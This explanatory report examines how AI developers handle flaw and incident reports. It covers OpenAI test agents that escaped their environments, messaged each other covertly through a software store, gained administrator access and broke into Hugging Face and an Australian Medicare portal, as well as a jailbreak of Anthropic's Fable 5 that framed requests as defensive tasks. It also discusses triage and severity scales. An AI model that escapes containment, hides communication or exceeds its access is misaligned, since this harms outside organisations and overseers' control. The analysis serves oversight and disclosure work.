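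OpenAI could have stopped its agents before there was a victim to notify. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff linked this to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using a software store to exchange messages and to get into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

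On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the store, staff found that the agents had also gained administrator access. OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. A day later, agents found a new way onto the internet. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders had not seen the significance of the agents' messages to one another. The company's own staff had reported the problem, with good evidence, weeks before any outsider could.

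### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff and the computing power to run a large model. Other victims may not notice an attack. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into during Irregular's tests did not notice. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into an Australian government portal for statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. The portal had blocked some of the information the agent wanted, and the agent found a way round. It read public and non-public files, including aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but apparently no patients' records. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) reports that the agent also wrote files to an internal server.

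OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, while reviewing its models' past behaviour after the Hugging Face incident, and told the government on 10 September. At a parliamentary hearing in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

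| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents broke in | 11 to 13 July | 18 June |
| Victim found out | By 16 July | From OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI found out | 20 July | 11 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Days from break-in to notice | 9 at most | 84 |

For the first 54 of the 84 days, OpenAI did not know about the breach. It spent the other 30 "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company needs some time to avoid raising a false alarm, but a month is hard to justify because the government could have used that time to check its own records and close the security hole.

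OpenAI also delivered the news poorly, by writing to a public mailbox that researchers use to report possible vulnerabilities in Medicare's systems. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, informed the national cyber security centre on 15 September. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then heard the news on a weekend, and he called both the delay and the manner of notification unacceptable.

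The mailbox was an understandable choice, since an outside researcher with a similar finding would have written there. But OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own agent, and such a report needs to reach somebody senior on the day it arrives. Kwon said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

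Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would now notify victims at once, even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company is also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. There is some early evidence of improvement. The company now monitors models in training as they work, and KBC reports that OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. That is one case, from a time when the company was under intense scrutiny.

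OpenAI had also introduced a process for such incidents in September. Rai reports in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* that any employee can flag one for investigation. This could help with warnings like those staff found in June, but a government agency that finds strange files on its server still has to work out whose AI agent put them there to know which company to contact.

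### How many abuse reports developers receive

The figures from these cases do not show how developers handle complaints from victims. Outsiders estimated the number of Grok's images by counting the images. Information Age reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, but that figure counts warnings the company sent.

X now has to report to Ofcom every quarter on what it does when users report suspected hate and terror content. Ofcom announced in October that it had received the first report. According to The News International, X had become faster at responding, but Ofcom still had serious concerns. These reports cover posts on a social network and, so far, a different kind of harm from that caused by Grok's images.

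OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to publish how many abuse reports about their AI models they receive from non-users, or how many of those they uphold or answer. The number of accounts a company bans is a poor substitute. It could rise because more victims complained, abuse became more common or the company's classifiers improved, and it does not show how often a complaint led to a change in the model.

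## What happens when a government hears of a flaw through another route?

Developers normally decide how serious a reported flaw is and what to do about it, but in June 2026 the US government made that decision for Anthropic. Officials heard of a way around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released two days earlier, and judged it a threat to national security. Anthropic examined the same finding and thought it minor, but about a day later the model was offline for every user.

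### From a test at Amazon to a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same model, which Anthropic considers better than all but the most skilled experts at finding and exploiting security holes in software. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to everyone, with classifiers meant to stop people using it for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

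Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud business, AWS. That week, Amazon researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards and found that the model would do some security work it normally refused if they worded the request as a routine defensive task. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, as a researcher would in any coordinated disclosure.

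On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a call with White House officials about something else. He mentioned the finding, two people familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan, and the officials encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, they said. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because hackers using it could threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to him the same day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. At least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios, which does not name them.

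An Anthropic source said the government called the company at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick putting both models under export controls, so Anthropic needed government approval before any foreign national could use them. Under US export rules, giving a foreigner access to a controlled technology counts as an export, even if that person lives in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order also covered its own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

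The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. The public had been able to use the model for less than four days before losing access for about eighteen days.

### What remains disputed

Most of what outsiders know about the calls comes from unnamed people on one side or the other, and their accounts conflict.

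It is unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. Politico reported that the government had asked the company for feedback on the new model, according to the Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. Herrera and Nolan's sources described Jassy's remark as almost accidental. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations, which is consistent with both accounts. If officials had asked for the test, Amazon was acting as an outside evaluator. Otherwise, it bypassed Anthropic, which it partly owns, and went to the government within days of finding a flaw.

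It is also unclear how long Anthropic had to respond before the government heard about the flaw, because Amazon has not said when it first contacted the company (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). If the tests began after the launch, Anthropic had the report for at most two days before Jassy's call, while software vendors commonly get ninety days to respond.

The administration's main charge is that Anthropic refused a reasonable request. David Sacks, a White House adviser, made the charge on X on Saturday 13 June. He wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had got through the guardrails separating the public model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to act. Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026) quotes Sacks as writing that Amodei "refused" to "fix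 the jail break or de-deploy the model", and that officials then issued the order "reluctantly". Sacks also accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety, although it had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

Sacks based his account on conversations with people inside and outside government, and introduced it as "what I believe to be true", according to the part of his post reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). An official told Axios that the administration had spoken with Anthropic for hours early on Friday. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the effort lasted nearly 24 hours, which is possible only if it began on Thursday evening, about when Amazon raised the alarm. Anthropic's source says the government gave no sign that it saw Fable 5 as a national security threat before the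 90-minute warning. These accounts may be partly consistent if the earlier calls were about the jailbreak and nobody mentioned national security until the afternoon.

Anthropic doesn't deny keeping the model online, so it did decline to withdraw it. The claim that it refused to fix the flaw is weaker, because the eventual fix was a new classifier that took up to two and a half weeks to train, test and agree with the government. Withdrawing the models was the only part of the request that Anthropic could have met within the 90-minute deadline. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have been enough, and that Anthropic's real mistake was to dismiss the finding as isolated.

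The finding may have been only part of the reason for the order. The Washington Post, as cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and that officials had lost trust in Anthropic over the growing list of organisations with access to Mythos. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a group linked to China had gained access. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Sacks denied that the order was connected to Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

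### Was the bypass serious?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, described the results as a few minor vulnerabilities that were already publicly known. The company said the government had so far given it only verbal evidence.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried could also write such code, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

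Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure, reached a similar view after reading Amazon's report, which Anthropic had sent her privately for her opinion. She told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*) that the researchers had used only known flaws and flaws they had planted themselves, and had found nothing new in real software. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that the model had done what defenders most need it to do by finding a weakness, repairing it and testing the repair. Any attempt to remove that ability, she wrote, "would only weaken the model for defense".

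Moussouris's assessment is the best outside evidence available, though Anthropic chose her and she had signed an open letter against the controls. About 100 security professionals eventually signed the letter, according to Kahn. Moussouris said she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report, so the other signatures are better evidence of what the profession thought of the order than of what it thought of the finding. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat". That has no bearing on whether she was right, but it suggests that consulting her may have made matters worse.

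The administration's concern still has some merit because the tests used easy material. Even a small model can find known flaws, so Fable 5's success in finding them reveals little about what the same technique would have produced on code with undiscovered flaws. Mythos is dangerous because it can find undiscovered flaws and chain several together into an attack. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of these abilities, and describes the behaviour as a borderline case that its classifiers block only as a precaution. A more convincing test would use the technique on difficult, unfamiliar code and compare the results with those of Mythos 5. Anthropic's account doesn't describe such a test, and officials have published no evidence of their own.

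Officials also treated Fable 5 differently from the models that had matched it. One told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because they were below the level Mythos had set. This distinction makes sense if officials were worried about what a jailbroken Fable 5 might do next, but less so if they were worried about what Amazon had shown, since anyone could get the same results from GPT-5.5 without a jailbreak.

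### What the fix cost

Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. (CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* puts the figure at 99.9%, but Anthropic's own post gives it only as over 99%.) If exactly 1% of attempts got through, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and repeated attempts would also give its monitoring more to detect.

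The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris had warned. Anthropic had already deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, and according to the open letter, security professionals were joking about it on launch day. The company has not said how many more harmless requests it now blocks, although it published such figures for its classifiers on chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether programmers lose a few minutes a month or give up on the model for some kinds of work.

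It is also unclear how much safety they got in return. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, so an attacker loses very little on the tasks in Amazon's report. The fix protects people mainly if the technique would have produced something more harmful from Fable 5 on harder code.

According to Anthropic, testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own specialists thought well of the safeguards in place when it ordered the shutdown. Lutnick did not concede that the order was a mistake. He wrote to Anthropic that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to a BBC report cited by ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls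 on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*.

The process took 19 days, from Jassy's call to the lifting of the controls. That is fast for a model flaw, and government pressure probably helped. But a developer can usually build a classifier while people keep using the model. Here, everybody lost access to it, including the defenders, while other models that could do the same tasks stayed online.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers never meant for AI systems that the public uses online. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, criticised what he called "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law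 that sets a fair, transparent process based on technical facts. In June, it was unclear what would resolve the situation, and one source in an Axios article quoted by Willison (2026) suggested the answer might be an "attitude fix" at Anthropic.

### What Anthropic promised afterwards

Anthropic said it would set up a team to monitor its key channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It will begin preliminary mitigations for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks. It also opened its HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks and began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

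Anthropic separately promised the government that when it identifies significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify the appropriate officials, and share its new safeguards for them to test. It also promised officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, with its technical staff on hand during the tests.

Amazon welcomed these steps in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, an AWS post by its cloud security chief, Amy Herzog. She said that Amazon's own testers had helped strengthen Fable 5's protections, and she praised Anthropic's "commitments and SLAs" for responding to reports. A service-level agreement (SLA) normally sets a response time that a customer can hold a supplier to, but Anthropic's post gives no time in hours or days for answering a finder or notifying the government.

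The promises might not have prevented the events of June. Round-the-clock monitoring helps when a report would otherwise sit unread, but Anthropic had evidently read Amazon's report in time to argue about it on Friday. Anthropic has promised to notify officials of *significant* jailbreaks, but it considered this one minor, so it could have kept that promise and still said nothing while Jassy told Bessent. Agreeing in advance on what counts as significant would help more. Closer contact might also give officials somebody to ask before they act on a report from an investor or a competitor.

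### What the law requires developers to report

California, New York, the EU and the US federal government have each created a formal route for reports about AI.

| Route | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives the report | What other developers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models must, and the public may | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 |
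| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers must | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Whatever the office includes in its annual reports |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must | "Without undue delay", with limits of 2 to 15 days in a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing by right |
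| Clearinghouse under the US order of 2 June 2026 | Anthropic has promised to take part | None mentioned by Anthropic | Federal agencies | Not yet clear |

None of the three laws would have required Anthropic to report Amazon's finding, because they cover incidents, not jailbreaks that have hurt nobody. California's SB 53 applies to "critical safety incidents". According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these include a loss of control or a theft of the model that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls. A catastrophic risk means something like 50 or more deaths or over $1 billion in damage. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers.

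The 15 days run from when the developer "discovers" the incident, but Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists "discover" among the terms the Act leaves undefined. The Act would not have applied to the Medicare break-in, since nobody was injured, but the case shows why the definition matters. Under a similar rule, a deadline counted from when OpenAI found the breach would have passed halfway through the 30 days it spent checking the facts. If the count started only when OpenAI was sure of the facts, it might barely have begun by the time OpenAI told the Australian government.

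That gap was one reason Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies in September 2026 how to widen the duty. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he wanted the duty to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the summer's hacks. The state published broad recommendations for legislation on 18 November (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026). The existing threshold remains until lawmakers change it.

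SB 53 is unusual in requiring the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. When Mondaq published its guidance, the office had not yet released its official reporting system and offered only contact details. Members of the public must also explain why what they are reporting counts as a critical safety incident, which is difficult when the developer holds most of the evidence.

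The Act also protects some of a developer's employees from retaliation if they disclose a catastrophic risk. That protection doesn't cover outside finders such as Amazon's researchers, who would have to rely on a company's safe harbour.

New York's law places a similar duty on large developers, with a much shorter deadline of 72 hours. That is enough time to report that something has happened but rarely enough to explain it, so New York officials may get earlier but less complete reports than California officials do.

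The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's in a way that matters for ordinary users, because it includes a single death or serious harm to one person's health. It also covers major disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and violations of fundamental rights. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice agree to send a first report within two days for a major disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious security breach involving the model, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. They also agree to tell users and other outsiders how to report serious incidents.

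In the dosing example, the father noticed the mistake in time, so no law would require a report. If he had given the wrong dose and seriously injured his daughter, a developer covered by the EU rules might have to report it within fifteen days. California would not require a report, since one child's injury from bad advice is neither a loss of control nor a catastrophe. In either place, the developer can report only what it knows about, so a legal deadline doesn't help the family if no one there reads the complaint they sent through the thumbs-down button.

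The federal clearinghouse is the least defined of the four routes. President Trump's order of 2 June, on promoting AI innovation and security, provided for it a week before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic calls it an "interagency cybersecurity vulnerability clearinghouse" and lists taking part in it as one of its voluntary commitments. Judging by its name, it deals mainly with weaknesses in ordinary software, including those that AI models find, and a jailbreak may not count as one. If it does accept jailbreaks and pass them on, it would be the only route of the four designed to tell other developers about a jailbreak in time for them to test their own models.

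## How do developers separate serious reports from noise?

Amazon's finding about Fable 5 reached a cabinet secretary two days after the model's release, but most reports join a long queue, and someone at the developer has to decide which ones an engineer should investigate. Reviewers may spend time on reports that turn out to be unimportant, or close one that mattered.

### From the queue to a deadline

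A reviewer removes duplicates, reproduces the failure, judges the harm, finds the team that owns the problem and sets a deadline.

Duplicate reports are harder to identify for jailbreaks than for ordinary software bugs. Software duplicates are often easy to find because two reports that lead to the same faulty code describe the same bug, but a jailbreak has no faulty line to compare. Shen and colleagues sorted prompts into families by counting the edits needed to turn one prompt into another. This method matches a copied prompt with a few words changed but misses one that somebody has rewritten from scratch.

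Hundreds of jailbreak reports with different wording may share a few causes, because techniques can be combined in many ways. Sixty techniques can form 1,770 different pairs. The non-profit FAR.AI built tools to combine more than 60 publicly documented techniques and found 448 distinct universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). To group reports properly, a reviewer has to remove one technique at a time and see whether the attack still works. Counting duplicates also helps, since a jailbreak that five strangers find in a week is easy to find.

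Next, the reviewer tries to reproduce the failure, often without everything the finder had. Kumari's *Explained* describes Crescendo, a technique Microsoft identified that leads a model towards forbidden content through a series of harmless-looking questions, sometimes in fewer than ten exchanges. As with the dosing error, the last question alone would probably not reproduce the failure. The safeguards may also have changed since the finder's attempt, so the reviewer needs the date as well as the prompt. Anthropic, for example, warns that its cybersecurity classifiers might change in response to feedback.

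Failing to reproduce a reported flaw is a weak reason to close the report, because even a long search can miss a flaw. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. A few days later, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reported that a jailbreak had got the same model to help with a cyberattack. The results don't conflict, because FAR.AI had deliberately used a basic set of attacks.

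To judge the harm, the reviewer asks what the model's answer would let somebody do. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, breaking into systems to test them | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large share as a precaution |
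| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

These groups let a reviewer ask which kind of work a technique unlocked, rather than argue over the word "jailbreak". Reviewers can rule out some reports immediately. For example, Anthropic does not treat a trick that reveals Claude's system prompt as a cybersecurity risk, and it publishes those prompts itself. The second group is the hardest to judge because a professional tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit, and the transcript may not show who is asking or whether they have permission.

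The reviewer then has to assign the report to one team, or sometimes two. Product engineers could add a units check for the dosing error this week, while the training team works on the underlying mistake for months. If the reviewer assigns only the units check and closes the report, nobody may ever start on the underlying mistake.

Finally, the reviewer sets a deadline. A team can commit to one date for confirming the failure and another for a temporary measure, but it can't promise a date for a fix that depends on retraining. The reviewer also has to define what counts as fixed. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The target for a jailbreak therefore has to be a low success rate, such as less than once in a thousand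 attempts.

### Failures that happen only sometimes

Because a model's output varies, the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. The table shows what this means for a reviewer and an attacker, assuming each attempt is independent.

| How often the failure occurs | Chance that a reviewer sees it in 3 tries | Chance that an attacker gets it in 20 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
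|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 88% | Over 99.9% | 5 |
| 1 in 5 | 49% | 99% | 14 |
| 1 in 20 | 14% | 64% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 18% | 299 |

A rule like OpenAI's for hijacked agents, which accepts only failures that can be reproduced at least 50% of the time, would exclude everything below the first row. But an attack that works one time in twenty will probably succeed within 20 tries, and almost certainly within 100. Each retry takes an attacker a few seconds and can be automated.

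The threshold makes more sense if failed attempts are risky for the attacker. Suppose each failure has a 10% chance of getting the account banned. An attack that works half the time would succeed before a ban in 91% of cases, but one that works 5% of the time would succeed in only 34%. This protection disappears when the attacker doesn't need an account, as with a malicious web page that other people's agents visit.

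The rule is also harder to apply than it looks. A reviewer might run an attack ten times and require five successes. An attack that works half the time will fail this test 38% of the time, and one that works only 40% of the time will pass it 37% of the time. With 100 runs and 50 successes required, the 40% attack would pass only about 3% of the time, but the attack that works half the time would still fail nearly as often as it passed.

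A developer could instead estimate how many people a failure will affect. A failure that occurs in 60% of 100 monthly conversations happens 60 times a month, while one that occurs in 5% of 20,000 happens 1,000 times. If the two are equally harmful, the second should come first, even though it would not pass the 50% test. The finder usually can't supply the number of conversations, but the developer can estimate it from its own records.

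### Why most reports that pass a filter are still noise

Suppose a developer receives 10,000 reports a month, of which 50 are serious. Its filter, which could be software or a quick human check, catches 90% of the serious reports and wrongly passes 5% of the rest.

The filter passes 45 serious reports. It also passes 5% of the other 9,950, or about 498, so reviewers receive about 543 reports, only 8% of them serious. At half an hour each, the review takes about 271 hours a month, nearly two full-time jobs. Although the filter is fairly accurate, it passes about eleven false alarms for each serious report because serious reports are so rare.

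| Filter | Serious reports passed | Others passed | Share that are serious | Review hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 9,950 | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly passes 5% | 45 | 498 | 8% | 271 |
| Catches 95%, wrongly passes 5% | 47 or 48 | 498 | 9% | 273 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly passes 1% | 45 | 100 | 31% | 72 |
| Two filters in a row, each 90% and 5% | 40 or 41 | 25 | 62% | 33 |

To save reviewers time, the developer should reduce false alarms. Using two filters in a row appears to take the fewest hours, but it loses nine or ten serious reports a month instead of five. The last row also assumes that the filters make unrelated mistakes. If both reject short, badly written reports, the second will remove little of the well-written nonsense that passes the first, and the first may reject the father's "wrong dose, too high".

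Serious reports that the filter rejects are hard to find afterwards. In the original example, the filter rejects about 9,457 reports, five of them serious. A reviewer who spent 50 hours reading 100 rejected reports would have about a 5% chance of finding any of the five. A faster check would be to reword old reports that turned out to be serious, put them back into the queue, and count how many the filter recognizes as serious. This measures how well the filter handles familiar problems, but it may still miss new kinds of failure.

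Spending less time on each report doesn't necessarily help either. At six minutes each, the 543 reports would take 54 hours to review. But a reviewer can't rerun a ten-minute conversation in that time, so they would be judging how well people write.

### Reports written by machines

With language models, writing a report takes much less effort than checking one, as curl's maintainers found before they ended their bug bounty in January 2026. In the example above, another 10,000 reports, none of them serious, would nearly double the review time to 521 hours and cut the share of serious reports to 4%. If the new reports were convincing enough for the filter to pass 10% of them, the review would take 771 hours.

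Curl's experience applies only partly to model safety. A typical false software report describes a plausible flaw, and a maintainer has to read the code to find out that it isn't there. A chatbot report can be easier to check because, if it includes the full prompt, the developer can automatically run that prompt 20 times before anybody reads the description. The developer may also have a record of the conversation, which would make it hard for the person reporting to invent one. An AI company can also afford more reviewers than the small group that maintains curl.

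Automatic reruns don't help when a report is accurate but exaggerates the importance of the failure. Someone has to decide whether an odd answer about chemistry matters, and a model can write three persuasive pages arguing that it does. Developers also can't rerun a failure reported by a victim who doesn't know the prompt that caused it.

Model safety teams are more likely to be flooded with genuine jailbreaks that add nothing new. FAR.AI reports that it spent about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and about $278 to find one for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a company paid $500 for each new jailbreak, anyone with similar tools could produce them at a profit until the company refused to pay for variations. The DEF CON organisers had a slower version of this problem with their $50 awards. A bounty programme can avoid it by paying for each new technique rather than each prompt, but reviewers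 then have to work out which technique made each prompt succeed.

It is unclear how many useless reports are already written by machines. Most reports to Google's bounty programs led to no fix, but those were mainly security reports, and people can also write useless reports themselves.

### What automated triage gets wrong

The obvious response is to have models read the reports too. 0DIN, the independent bounty business, has automated part of the work. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes how 0DIN's software gives a model's answer a fidelity score from 0 to 100, based on how much prohibited content it contains. 0DIN uses these scores to help produce a rating from 0 to 10 for triage and disclosure. The software covers subjects including illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright. This works for jailbreaks on those subjects, but it would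 miss an answer that gives the wrong dose of an ordinary medicine, because that answer contains no prohibited content.

Measured error rates vary widely with the task. The grader in Anthropic's public jailbreak challenge, which had a fixed set of questions, was rarely wrong. GPT-4o-mini missed nearly two-thirds of the user feedback that Liu and colleagues asked it to find in ordinary conversations. A filter with the same miss rate would pass only 18 of the 50 serious reports in the example. The judge that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested did worse than chance on some of their real cases.

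None of these tests involved sorting incoming flaw reports, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. But the gap is a reason for caution about using models for triage, where reports arrive without a marking scheme.

Jailbreak reports cause two further problems for a model that reads them. The first is that their text may trigger the model's own safeguards. Resilient Cyber reports that when its author used Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks, a classifier passed his request to an older model. Hugging Face had the same trouble when it tried to analyse the attack on its systems. A developer therefore needs a triage model without the usual blocks, kept where outsiders can't use it. The second problem is that the reports contain text written to make a model disobey, and a dishonest finder could add an instruction to rate the report as critical. So the triage model should not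 be able to approve a payment or close a report on its own.

People also make bad triage decisions, as OpenAI's on-call staff did when they let the ExploitGym test continue after an early warning.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Reviewers will disagree about which reports are serious unless they share a standard. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back after the government's shutdown, it said that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to handle most urgently, and that governments had no agreed way to decide when to act. In early July 2026, it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, prepared with industry partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

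The reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools do the same | It greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and types of attack |
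| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the answers. If the model writes 20 exploits and only two work, the score falls because an expert still has to pick out those two.

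The reviewer adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. However, a jailbreak with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Adding is reasonable on a scale where each point multiplies the risk. For example, if each point doubled the risk, two more points would quadruple it.

People may then raise the level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software; no fix is likely soon; or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with other open findings. The rule prevents a manager who wants to protect a launch from getting a high score lowered, but the manager could still influence the score earlier, when somebody decides which existing tools to compare the jailbreak with.

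Anthropic illustrates the comparison with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In two of its three scenarios, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month, when no other tool could, and the jailbreak is rated serious. In the third, a jailbroken model does essentially the same thing today, but the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the model adds no capability.

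Among the other examples in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and getting the model to produce a database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

### Should a jailbreak become less serious when rival models improve?

The moving comparison has a good argument behind it. If ten free tools already do a task for an attacker, stopping an eleventh from doing it protects almost nobody and makes that tool less useful to defenders, so engineers should spend their time on jailbreaks that give attackers something new.

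This reasoning becomes a problem when several developers use it at once. Suppose three companies have equally capable models, and each model has a jailbreak that unlocks the same attack. Each company can score its own jailbreak at zero because the attack is available from the other two. All three then leave the flaw open, even though the attack would become unavailable if they all fixed it. The weakest safeguards on the market would set the standard for everyone. FAR.AI's results suggest that this could matter, since it spent over $14,200 without finding a universal jailbreak for either Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but found one for Grok 4.5 for $58.

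The scale also rewards delay, because if a developer leaves a report for six months, its level may drop simply because other models have caught up, even though nobody has fixed anything. If rival developers tightened their safeguards instead, the old jailbreak would rate as more serious, and the developer would have to reopen a report it had closed. A level is therefore hard to interpret without the date and the list of tools the reviewer used for comparison.

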